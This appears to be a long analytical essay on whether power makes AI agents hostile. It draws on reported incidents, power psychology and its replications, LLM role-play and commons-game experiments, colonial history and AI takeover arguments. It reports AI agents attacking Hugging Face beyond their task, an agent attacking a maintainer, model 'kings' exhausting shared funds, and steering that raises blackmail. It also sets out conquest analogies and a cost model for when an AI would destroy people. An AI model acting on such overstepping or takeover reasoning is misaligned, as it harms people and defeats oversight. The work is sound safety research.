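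About 60% of the agents attacked the company mainly to find out how they were scored. They already had a way to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company that had not obstructed them, largely because they were wrong about how OpenAI would judge their work.

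None of the listed reasons is anger or revenge. The agents did express excitement in their reasoning, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others. However, METR doesn't report looking for anger, and it warns that it didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

Some agents avoided harm that an angry attacker might have welcomed. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, though it continued the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and one agent gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

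The agents' reaction to losing access is more direct evidence about obstruction. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one supposed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another wondered whether it could get new login details, then waited, and a third told the other agents that the old details no longer worked. They may have stayed calm because they took the lockout for a technical fault and had nobody to blame, like the boys at Middle Grove who attributed their missing clothes to the laundry. Most of the agents had also stopped running by then, so few were left to react.

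Instrumental aggression fits this case much better than reactive aggression, but the evidence has large gaps. METR could not query the main model involved, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

### Refusals that nobody reports

People hear about these incidents because they are striking. PC Gamer describes matplotlib's volunteers as facing a tidal wave of AI-generated code, so they have presumably turned down many other contributions. The Shambaugh case is compatible with one rejected agent in ten writing an attack on a maintainer, which would be a serious problem for every open-source project. It is also compatible with a rate of one in 100,000, which a strange instruction from an operator might be enough to explain.

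The other evidence is also selective. METR studied only agents that had joined the message board, and most of the agents in the test never did. AISI reported how many runs went as intended, but it had removed some of the usual safeguards. The parking disputes came from YouTube videos that their posters had labelled as rude or nasty, so drivers who apologised and moved their cars are probably underrepresented.

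METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would give a fuller picture of misbehaviour, but it would leave out agents that respond well to a refusal. A software project could capture some of these cases by recording every AI contribution it rejects and what the agent does next.

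The missing cases may also affect later models. Future models will probably train on news stories about the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and on much less text about agents that accepted a refusal and moved on to another task. The news stories directly describe what an AI did under pressure, and in experiments by Tice and colleagues, text of this kind influenced models far more than novels did.

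## Does power make people less empathic, and does it change language models?

The volunteer who rejected MJ Rathbun's code had the final say, and so did Hugging Face when it locked out the OpenAI agents. An AI with enough power could ignore a refusal and would have less reason to care what people thought of it. One influential theory holds that power makes people less considerate for much the same reason.

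The theory comes from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). According to Psych Safety's summary of the same name, they defined power as the capacity to change another person's condition by providing or withholding resources or by punishing them. They distinguished it from status, which is the respect others grant someone, and from authority, which comes with an institutional role. A guard whom every prisoner despises has power and authority but hardly any status.

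Powerful people receive more rewards and meet less interference, so according to the theory they should concentrate on getting what they want. They should notice rewards, feel cheerful, think quickly and act without much restraint. People with little power have more to fear, so they should watch for threats, feel worse, think carefully and hold back. In the working paper behind the article, *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000), the same psychologists add that people with little power attend to others' interests. For example, a clerk learns to read her manager's moods because he can dismiss her, but he has little need to notice hers.

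This predicts inattention rather than hatred. *Power and Social Information Processing* describes research in which people with power show something closer to contempt. They tend to see others as a means to their own goals, and to dehumanise those affected when they take drastic decisions. It cites a meta-analysis in which power correlated at 0.29 with negative judgements of other people, which is about 8% of the variation. Some of the dehumanising may be self-protection. A manager who has to dismiss 200 people may find it easier if he thinks of them as a number.

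### A letter on the forehead and a sarcastic email

In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at taking someone else's point of view. In one experiment, participants drew the letter E on their own foreheads just before meeting a partner. They could draw it so that it read correctly to the partner, or so that it read correctly to themselves and looked backwards to the partner. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* reports that powerful participants were less likely to draw it from the partner's perspective.

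In another experiment, 42 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. They then read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend did not. The students rated how sincere the friend would think it was.

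Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the email experiment with 2,969 people, mostly students, after asking the original researchers for advice. The table shows the average sincerity ratings, where higher numbers mean greater sincerity.

| | Recalled having power | Recalled being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 3.74 | 4.84 |
| Replication | 3.75 | 3.80 |

The original difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large. In the replication it was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, so any real effect is probably tiny. The ratings from people who recalled having power were almost the same in both studies, but the people who recalled being powerless were no longer unusually sensitive in the replication.

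The evidence on the forehead letter is less clear. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated that experiment in person and then online with American and British participants. Only the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, but its confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33 is too wide to rule out either a fairly large effect or no effect.

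A related idea is that power weakens mirroring, the tendency to copy other people's movements in one's own body or brain. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* reports no such effect. One of its experiments compared 56 people who had recalled having power, 60 who had recalled being powerless and 30 who had written about something neutral.

### Remembered power and real power

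In most of these experiments, participants wrote for a few minutes about a time when they had power, rather than being given any. Researchers assumed that the memory would put them in a similar state of mind. The method remains popular. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, a recent study, had people write about 200 words on controlling others or being controlled. But in some preregistered experiments, the task didn't even make participants feel more powerful.

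*How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out another weakness, which is that researchers don't control how people go about remembering. Someone who recalls the whole scene, including what everyone else wanted, may get some practice understanding others just before the test.

Lammers et al. defend the method, which they found works better when the memory comes easily. They suggest that some replications failed because participants found it hard to remember an occasion. This doesn't plausibly explain why the email experiment failed to replicate. If a third of the people in the replication had remembered easily and shown the original effect, and nobody else had shown any, the overall difference would have been about 0.26 standard deviations, well above the confidence interval's upper limit of 0.10.

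The broader theory has held up better than these experiments. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 1,712 effects from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and found the theory well supported. Power was more strongly linked to the things the theory predicts it will increase, such as good mood and uninhibited behaviour, than to the things it predicts power will reduce, such as attention to threats. Power influenced behaviour mostly through people's feelings.

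However, empathy was not among the eight outcomes in that test. A person can become more cheerful and impulsive without caring any less about others. Combining studies also doesn't correct their flaws, so the result is weak evidence on whether remembering power is a good substitute for having it.

In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, a meta-analysis of 245 samples, Wei and Jiao (2025) found that feeling powerful explained behaviour better than having power did. Having power made people feel more powerful, which was linked to less restraint, but having power was also directly linked to more restraint. This would make sense if a real position brings duties and scrutiny. For example, a new head teacher may feel powerful and still choose her words more carefully than she did as a teacher.

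### Does power change people or free them?

A rival view is that power lets people act on motives they already have. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) write in *Interpersonal Power* that power usually brings a sense of entitlement, but that its consequences are not always negative and that it frees people to express themselves. If this view is right, power should make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, so an average over many people might show almost no change.

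Research on helping and sharing fits this pattern. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), an analysis of 105 effects, estimated that temporary power reduced such behaviour by 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.10. But the effects varied widely. The variances within and between studies add up to about 0.46, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 0.7. If the true effects follow a bell curve, power would have made people more helpful in about 45% of the comparisons.

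Differences in character are only one possible reason for this variation, because the experiments also differed in how they gave people power and what kind of help they measured. The finding counts against a simple rule that power makes people selfish, but it doesn't show that power reveals the character they already had.

If the rival view holds for a language model, the effect of power would depend on which dispositions it frees. A model that treats people well while they can correct it might care about them, or it might only have learned how to behave under supervision. Its conduct would look the same in both cases until the supervision ended.

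### Guards and prisoners

The most famous demonstration of what power does to people is the Stanford prison experiment, which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo ran in 1971. College students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and the experiment ended after guards abused prisoners physically and psychologically. Psychologists have argued about the study for decades.

One problem is that the students received both power over the prisoners and a role they already knew from films and the news. A guard who shouted at a prisoner may have changed because nobody could stop him, or he may have been imitating the guards he had seen. The distinction matters even more for a language model, since it learns to imitate characters during pretraining.

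In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had language models play a guard and a prisoner. In each of 2,000 conversations, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner sent nine. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, or left their personalities unspecified. They excluded two of the five models from the analysis because their conversations failed too often, for example when the models swapped roles.

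Software then scored the messages for toxicity, harassment and violence. The guard's assigned personality influenced the scores most, but abusive language also appeared when neither agent had one. This abuse may not be evidence that power corrupts models, because the guard's instructions always included the goal of maintaining order and control. Some of the prompts also warned both agents that the conversation might contain toxic or abusive language, which a model could easily take as a description of what it should write.

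The guards were about as abusive whether the prisoner wanted to escape or wanted time in the yard. If they had been reacting to a threat, an escape attempt should have provoked them more. But most prisoners who wanted to escape never tried to persuade the guard, including 91% of those played by Llama 3, so many guards may not have known there was a threat.

These models are now old, and all the power in the experiment was imaginary. The experiment shows that a model asked to play a guard may write abusive dialogue, which is closer to a novelist writing a mugger's lines than to an AI starting to mistreat people.

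### Kings and peasants

More recent work gives models power through the rules of a game instead of a description of a prison. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which four people share a fund of $120. Each $3 a player takes earns that player 1 point, while each $3 left in the fund earns each of the four players 0.75 points. Taking $3 therefore leaves the taker 0.25 points better off and each of the others 0.75 points worse off.

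The people in the original experiment played once, but Borah had four copies of a model play up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the fund doubled, up to $120. If less than $12 remained, the fund collapsed. The game had four versions.

- All four players are equal citizens and can take up to $30 each.
- Three workers choose first. A boss then sees what they took and can also take up to $30.
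- Three peasants choose first, and a king can then take everything that is left.
- The king can do the same, but also announces the size of the fund to the peasants beforehand and may lie about it.

Suppose the peasants take $15 each in the first round, leaving $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 points for that and 15 more for the $60 left in the fund, which then doubles to $120. If every round went this way, he would earn 240 points over 12 rounds, or 245 if he took everything in the last round.

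The table shows how often the fund lasted all 12 rounds for six of the 11 models. Each figure comes from only five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

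As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what the peasants had left and ruined the fund almost at once. The four players together earned an average of 42 points, compared with 1,032 when they were equals. Even if the king had received all 42 points, he would have earned far less than the 258 each player averaged as an equal.

Bad planning seems to be the main reason models exhausted the lake in the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues, but it explains the results less well here. When Borah separately asked GPT-4o mini how much a player could sustainably take, it answered correctly every time. Each of the six models in the table also chose the better long-term strategy in at least 92% of separate questions about it. The models apparently understood the value of restraint, but as kings they mostly didn't restrain themselves.

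GPT-4o and o3 were the most restrained kings in the table. In the runs Borah examined that lasted to the end, they took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one. A purely selfish king should do nearly the same, since the peasants' cooperation has no value to him after the last round. The same problem affects Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade with AI systems, where a fixed end to the relationship removes the reason for peace. A powerful AI that treated people well only as long as it needed them would look benevolent for a long time.

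None of this is evidence of hostility, because the king had no way to hurt the peasants without enriching himself. Borah also had people classify samples of the models' written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic, but they would presumably have labeled the reasoning individualistic whether the king wanted the peasants to suffer or was merely greedy.

GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones, while smaller models took three to four times as much. The comparison is rough because the people played only one round. With no future income to protect, a selfish king would take everything. The models played multiple rounds, so those that took more than people did so despite having a stronger reason to hold back.

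### Power, role or a remembered study?

Borah argues that these results reflect power and not the associations of a title, because the games define power by who moves last and how much each player may take. But the prompts also told the models that they were kings, bosses and peasants, and in the main comparison the title changes whenever the power does. History books and fairy tales often describe kings who take everything, so the titles could also explain the results.

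The boss can take no more than a worker can. His only formal advantage is that he chooses last, after seeing what the others took. Yet across the 11 models, survival fell by 34.5% when one player became a boss. Either moving last is more tempting than it looks, or some models behave worse once they are told they are in charge. The 72.7% fall under a king is better evidence that power itself matters, because the king can take more.

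Models also act differently when told they are not in charge. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent ask another for something it ought to refuse, and varied which had the higher status. Agents with lower status were more likely to comply. This suggests that an AI given authority over other AIs might meet less resistance than it should. But some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the study doesn't show that a high-ranking AI could order others to commit serious crimes.

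A third possibility is that models reproduce a famous experiment from their training data. Campedelli and colleagues told some of their agents that the conversation was part of a study inspired by the Stanford prison experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which reports 41,904 trials based on seven classic experiments, found that some of the effects appeared in models only when the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence describing the model's persona could also erase, weaken or reverse an effect. If the prison scenario works the same way, a model that acts as a cruel guard may be doing little more than repeating published accounts of the original experiment.

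Researchers could separate the three explanations by choosing a setting that no famous experiment has used. For example, an AI called "scheduler" could allocate operating-theatre time in a hospital. In one version surgeons can overrule its decisions, and in another its decisions are final. If it ignored the surgeons' reasons only when they couldn't overrule it, power would be the likely cause. A third version could let surgeons overrule the AI but call it "commander", and a fourth could mention the Stanford experiment in passing.

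The researchers could test for cruelty as well as neglect by letting the AI do something unpleasant that gains it nothing, such as cancelling a surgeon's holiday when the operating theatre is already fully staffed.

### Power over people outside the laboratory

Some people have already given AI systems some authority over their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI, describes users who called it "Master", "owner" or "guru" and sought its permission, sometimes over 100 or more exchanges. Others treated it as a god. Some of these users deferred to it completely on marriage, career changes and religious practice.

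Unlike a king's share of $120, this power is real, because a person may leave a job or a husband on the AI's advice. But the user can end it by closing the window and asking a friend instead. Researchers could still use conversations like these to test whether a model treats people differently when they submit to it, by comparing the advice it gives a devoted follower with the advice it gives someone who asks the same question but argues back. Worse advice for the follower might come from the model's flattery, though, rather than from indifference or contempt.

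No known experiment has given a model overwhelming power over real people, and nobody could run one safely. Claims about how an AI would behave in that position therefore extrapolate from games, role-play and human psychology, and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A model that grabs imaginary dollars might still be careful with real lives, and a model that is careful while people can switch it off might stop being careful once they can't. The closest human parallels are conquest and rule over whole populations, which no laboratory has reproduced either.

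### Human causes that an AI may lack

Several of the reasons why power might change people come from facts about human life, such as people's dependence on each other. In the approach-inhibition theory, people with little power pay attention to others partly because others can reward and punish them. An AI agent also depends on people for electricity, computing power and permission to act, but that will influence it only if it has goals that need those things. An AI that pays attention to people because it cares about them would have no reason to stop once it no longer needed them.

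Some psychologists distinguish social power, which is control over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from other people's control. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply by researchers whose findings others had tried to replicate, argues that recalling the two kinds leads to different amounts of stereotyping. The evidence is disputed, but the distinction is useful for thinking about AI. A system that copied itself to servers nobody else controlled would gain a lot of personal power without gaining control over anyone.

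AI systems may also lack a second human cause of hostility, the desire for status. A person who has power but no respect, such as a despised guard, may humiliate others to get respect. Running on a computer doesn't require an AI to want respect, but it might still act as though it did, because it learned from human text full of people who do. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, wrote very much like a contributor with injured pride.

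People also respond to power physically. A confident person's heart may slow while a frightened person's races. The 2025 meta-analysis found that power affects behaviour mainly through feelings. A model has no heartbeat but does have emotion vectors. Weakening the "nervous" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to blackmail someone. This resembles the loss of inhibition that the theory predicts in powerful people, although Anthropic's researchers caused it by steering the model, not by giving it power.

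Researchers could safely test whether power would have the same effect on its own. They could measure the "nervous" vector while the hospital scheduler reads that its decisions are now final, then see whether any drop predicts how it treats the surgeons. They should also compare what the model has been told about its power with what it believes. Post-training presents a model as an assistant, so it may keep deferring to people after gaining control of something important. It could also read about an emergency, conclude that it is in charge, and stop listening to surgeons who can still overrule it.

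## When have dominant groups spared weaker populations, and when destroyed them?

In 1835 a party of Māori from New Zealand landed on the Chatham Islands, killed about 300 of the Moriori who lived there and enslaved the rest. Less than five years later, Britain signed a treaty with the Māori that promised to protect their land. British colonists had just come close to wiping out the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, so the treaty can't be explained by British gentleness alone. Scholars have proposed several explanations for why dominant groups destroy some peoples and spare others.

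The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe thought that whether newcomers spared or destroyed a native population depended on what they wanted. Rulers who live off a conquered people's labour need them alive, but settlers want the land, and the people on it are in their way. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) argues that settlers follow a logic of elimination, dissolving native societies and building a new one on the land they have seized. Wolfe distinguished this from genocide, since settlers can also remove a people by driving them away or absorbing them. Wolfe (2013) added that colonists generally begin by trying to persuade native people to work for them. He named Andean mining and Australian cattle farming among the exceptional industries that used native labour.

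Benjamin Valentino, an American political scientist, argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that small groups of leaders choose mass killing as a strategy to defeat a threat or carry out a radical plan, usually after milder methods have failed. In his account, mass killing doesn't require ordinary people to hate the victims. His theory predicts it when leaders feel seriously threatened, especially in guerrilla wars, because guerrillas depend on civilians for food and shelter.

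In *Why Not Kill Them All?* (2006), the sociologist Daniel Chirot and the psychologist Clark McCauley give emotion a larger role. They describe four motives for mass killing: convenience, revenge, fear, and a belief that the other group pollutes one's own. They argue that groups often fight but rarely kill on this scale because neighbouring groups trade, intermarry and develop codes of honour that limit violence, and because killing has disadvantages for the killers.

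Straus argues in *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) that researchers had paid too little attention to countries that came close to genocide and stopped. A condition such as civil war can look like a cause of genocide if one studies only countries that had both. Straus compares Rwanda, where extremists murdered at least half a million people in 1994, with Côte d'Ivoire, which went through a comparable crisis with far less killing. Côte d'Ivoire depended heavily on cocoa exports, which mass violence would have endangered, and its first president had brought several ethnic groups into government. A theory that lists only the causes of violence would leave out such restraints.

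### Measuring the risk

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff tried to identify the conditions for mass killing statistically. She examined 126 internal wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or a side in a civil war set out to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Six factors distinguished these 35 from the rest.

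| Risk factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.40 |
| An earlier genocide or political mass murder since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Low foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Rulers who represent an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| An ideology that justifies persecuting certain groups | 2.55 |
| More political upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

Each factor multiplies the odds of mass killing by its odds ratio. A country in crisis with none of the factors had a probability of 2.8%, which is odds of 0.028 ÷ 0.972, or about 0.029. With all six factors, the odds become

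0.029 × 3.40 × 3.39 × 2.58 × 2.56 × 2.55 × 1.70 ≈ 9.5.

Odds of 9.5 to 1 are a probability of about 90%. In 2001 only Iraq had all six.

Harff's model correctly identified 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass killing and 66 of the 91 that did not. It therefore gave 26 correct warnings and 25 false alarms, even though Harff had fitted it to these same crises.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff had measured conditions in the year before the killing for countries that had a genocide, but around the start of the crisis for the others. When Hazlett measured every country in the year before its crisis began, earlier genocide and minority rule no longer reliably predicted killing, but autocracy, ideology and low trade still did. Hazlett also built a model based on the strategic motives of threatened governments, and it made better forecasts, including for crises not used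 to build it. This is fairly good support for Valentino's argument.

Harff measured trade as a country's imports and exports relative to the size of its economy, not as its rulers' trade with the people they might kill. Her finding therefore doesn't show that doing business with a weaker group protects that group. She interprets high trade as a sign that a government respects the law and has foreign ties it could lose.

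We can also learn little about settlers from these statistics. Harff leaves out colonies, countries with fewer than 500,000 people, and killings by private groups without government complicity. Valentino's usual threshold for mass killing is 50,000 deaths within five years, and there were never that many Moriori or Tasmanians. We have to look at individual cases to understand what happens to small peoples facing much stronger ones.

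### The Moriori, Tasmania, California and the Herero

About 900 Māori armed with muskets invaded the Chatham Islands, home to about 1,700 Moriori, after better-armed rivals had driven them from their homeland. Moriori law forbade killing, and after a council the Moriori decided to offer the invaders peace and a share of what they had. The invaders attacked anyway. One of them later told a land court that they had acted according to their custom.

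Convenience explains this case better than fear. The Moriori posed no threat, and the invaders wanted somewhere to live and could take it easily. They also wanted slaves, which may be why they let most of the Moriori live. But they worked their slaves hard and stopped them from marrying, while diseases new to the islands spread. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Their descendants still live in New Zealand and on the islands.

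In Tasmania, settlers covered the best hunting grounds with sheep in the 1820s. Convicts did much of the farm work, so the settlers had little use for Aboriginal labour, as Wolfe's theory would predict. Aboriginal people fought back and killed more than 200 colonists, while colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men across the island in a line to drive out those who remained, but they caught only two people. The government then persuaded or pressured about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where most died of disease.

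The minister responsible for the colonies had warned Arthur that exterminating the Tasmanians would leave an indelible stain on the British government. The warning may have encouraged Arthur to remove people instead of killing them all, but it came too late to save their society.

California is a useful test of Wolfe's theory because the newcomers' need for labour changed quickly. In 1848, at the start of the gold rush, the military governor estimated that more than half the miners were Native people, many of whom worked for ranchers. Tens of thousands of immigrants then arrived, dug for gold themselves and saw Native miners as competitors. In 1851 California's governor told the legislature to expect a war of extermination, and the state paid militias to hunt Native people. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley counts between 9,492 and 16,094 killings of Native people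 from 1846 to 1873.

Yet Californians still wanted Native labour. An 1850 law let them force Native people to work, and kidnappers sold Native children as servants. A rancher's need for workers might protect the people on his ranch, but it gave a miner 50 miles away no reason to spare anyone. Theories that treat a dominant group as having one set of interests can't easily explain this. Nor can Valentino's focus on leaders, because many of the killers were settlers acting on their own.

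In 1904 the Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled and killed more than 100 settlers. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating them, partly because the colony needed them as labourers and cattle breeders. Lothar von Trotha, the general who took over the war, disagreed. After failing to surround the Herero in battle, his army drove them into a desert and cut them off from water. In October he ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found in the colony.

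The government in Berlin cancelled the order two months later. The army then put survivors in camps as forced labourers. Their value as workers kept some of them alive, but the work killed many others, and about half of the prisoners died. Leutwein's economic argument had not protected the Herero while the army was set on destroying them. Revenge and fear probably mattered as well as strategy.

### Treaties, trade and indirect rule

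When Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of them armed with muskets, and about 2,000 settlers. The settlers depended on Māori for food. In London, a parliamentary inquiry had recently condemned the treatment of native peoples elsewhere in the empire. Māori strength, trade and humanitarian pressure all favoured a treaty, so we can't tell from this case alone which mattered most.

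Later events suggest that strength mattered a great deal. By the late 1850s there were about as many settlers as Māori. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato region, and the colonial government afterwards confiscated more than a million hectares in Waikato and elsewhere. The Māori lost much of the rest through the courts and land purchases. The settlers got most of the land without exterminating the Māori, as one would expect if dominant groups kill only as a last resort.

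The French had few soldiers around the Great Lakes in the 17th and 18th centuries. They needed Native hunters to supply furs and Native warriors to fight the British, so they gave presents, settled disputes and married into Native families. This arrangement worked best while rival empires competed for allies. After 1815 Britain no longer backed Native nations against the United States, whose citizens wanted farmland. In 1830 Congress passed a law to move eastern Native nations beyond the Mississippi.

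Trade didn't protect everyone even under the French. Around 1730, the French and their Native allies tried to destroy the Meskwaki, or Fox, who had obstructed French trade with nations farther west. A dominant group that values trade may protect its trading partners and attack those who obstruct trade.

Britain conquered Northern Nigeria in the early 1900s and left the Muslim emirs in charge of local government. This system, called indirect rule, was cheap, and the few British officials there could not have governed millions of people themselves. But the people under it had to pay taxes, and officials forced many of them to build roads and railways. When the village of Satiru rebelled in 1906, troops under British command killed about 2,000 people.

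The Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private colony, is the strongest evidence against the view that useful people are safe. His agents needed Congolese people to gather rubber, and forced them to do it by taking hostages, burning villages and killing people. Historians generally believe that millions died of violence, hunger and disease. A ruler who can seize new workers from the next village loses little when the current ones die. People are therefore much better protected when they are individually hard to replace than when their rulers only need labour.

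### Killing and disease

A large fall in population doesn't by itself show that a conqueror tried to destroy anyone. The figures below are estimates, and some of the early ones are little better than guesses.

| People | Population before | Population after | Direct killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori | 1,700 (1835) | 101 (1862) | About 300 |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000–8,000 (1803) | 200 (1835) | 600–900 in the war of the 1820s |
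| Native Californians | 150,000 (1846) | 30,000 (1870) | 9,492–16,094 (1846–1873) |
| Herero | 60,000–80,000 (1904) | 15,000 (1911) | No reliable count |
| Māori | 70,000–90,000 (1840) | 42,000 (1896) | About 2,000 in the wars of 1845–1872 |

The Māori lost roughly half their population although Britain had no policy of killing them. Most of the decline came from diseases to which they had little resistance. In California, the killings Madley counted equal only about 8% to 13% of the Native population's decline.

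But policy can also cause deaths from disease. Hunger and crowding make infections deadlier, and a government that drives people off their food supply and into camps is responsible for many of the deaths that follow. The deaths of prisoners in the German camps are a clear example. At the other extreme, smallpox sometimes reached American communities before they had met a European. Most of the deaths in the table fall between these two cases.

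### Which conditions protected people?

There is good evidence that the capacity to resist protected weaker populations, because their treatment often got worse as the balance of power shifted against them. But weak resistance could make things worse. The Tasmanians and the Herero frightened colonists but were too weak to stop them. Not resisting didn't save the Moriori either. A people seems to have been safest when it could inflict heavy losses on its conquerors, or when they needed it as an ally against someone else.

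Hazlett's forecasts and the cases of Tasmania and South West Africa also give fairly good support to the idea that fear of a weaker group can lead a dominant group to destroy it. Fear clearly isn't necessary for such destruction, given what happened to the Moriori.

The evidence on ideology is harder to judge. It held up in Hazlett's corrected model, but Harff's category is very broad, covering strict communism, militant anticommunism, Islamic law and doctrines of ethnic superiority. In colonies, contempt for native people may have been as much an excuse for taking land as a reason. Democracy did not protect the people it excluded. Harff points out that 19th-century Australia and the United States combined elections for white people with ideologies that justified destroying indigenous peoples. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006), which uses data from 1820 to 1998,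 found that massacres were less likely at very high levels of democracy but did not become steadily rarer as democracy increased.

Dissenters and outside observers had weaker effects. Critics in London and Berlin changed how colonists treated people, but often after most of the killing had happened. Harff found that a country's membership of international organisations had no significant effect, though membership is a crude measure of outside pressure.

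The choice of cases biases all of these judgements. Comparing famous victims with famous survivors cannot show how common either outcome is. Peoples who were destroyed early left few records, and those who merged with their conquerors seldom appear in books about restraint. The cases here also come mostly from European empires over about 250 years, and they are not independent because officials and settlers carried ideas from one colony to another.

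### Conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Some writers on AI use the history of conquest to estimate how easily an AI could take power. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticises as simplistic the view that an AI could take over the world militarily only if it were stronger than everyone else combined.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses three conquerors of the early 16th century to argue that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning to conquer humans. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, each starting with a few hundred men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Their weapons and ships gave them an advantage, but in his view not an overwhelming one. He thinks they also had more experience of this kind of conquest, which made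 them better at choosing allies and judging when they could break a promise.

Critics object that European diseases explain much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that disease doesn't explain Afonso's success in Asia. He also argues that it matters less than it seems. If a force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has cut the region's strength by 90%, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. But an epidemic can also kill commanders and start wars of succession, so losing 90% of a population might destroy far more than 90% of a state's ability to fight. Kokotajlo has since read more history books and says they haven't changed his overall opinion.

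Cortés defeated the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards and a far larger number of Native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. The allies make his victory less astonishing but arguably more relevant as a precedent, because an AI could also recruit people who want to defeat other people.

None of this shows what an AI would do after it won. The Spanish kept conquered people alive largely because they wanted tribute and workers for their farms and silver mines. They rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges because they still needed allies to control the country. An AI that had machines to do its work and defend it would no longer have those reasons to keep its promises to human helpers.

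### The hopeful argument from nature

Another argument is that powerful agents rarely destroy weaker ones, even when their goals differ. Most relationships between species involve cooperation, avoidance or indifference. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish, and ignore most plankton. Criminal gangs and rival companies also tend to divide up markets instead of trying to destroy each other. A more capable AI would be better at destroying people, but also better at cooperating with them or avoiding them. On this view, greater capability is no reason to expect destruction more often.

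The argument is right that conflict is only one possibility, and that desperate opponents can inflict serious losses. But counting relationships between species is misleading, because most species have little that people want. People's record is much worse with animals whose forests they want to farm. The argument's supporters accept that indifferent people have destroyed rainforest species. Native Californians and gold miners likewise wanted the same valleys and rivers.

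Greater capability can also make it easier to take land than to buy it. A few settlers with muskets might find it easier to buy land from a people than to fight them, while a state with an army and railways might not. Whether an AI would leave people alone would therefore depend on how much their land, energy and materials were worth to it, and on how easily it could get the same things elsewhere.

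### An AI that needed nothing from people

A simple model helps to show which protections would remain. Suppose a ruler cares only about results. Let *T* be the value of a weaker people's labour and trade, *L* the extra value of their land and resources without them, *D* the damage they might do if left alone, and *C* the cost of destroying them. Destroying them pays if

L + D > T + C.

In Northern Nigeria, *T* and *C* were high, so it made sense to rule through the emirs. In Tasmania, *T* was close to zero for most settlers, while wool had raised *L* and the war had raised *D*. The model leaves out options such as expulsion, which may get a ruler most of *L* at a lower cost.

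Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so *T* is very high for them. If robots could provide all of these, *T* would fall to zero. For an overwhelmingly powerful AI, *D* and *C* would also be close to zero. Only *L* would remain, and if it were as tiny as the commenter in the first section guessed, the AI would have almost no self-interested reason either to kill people or to spare them.

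The period before that could be more dangerous. An AI might stop needing human workers while people could still shut it down or build a rival, so *T* would be low while *D* was still high, much as in Tasmania in the late 1820s. A conflict without hatred would also be most likely in this period.

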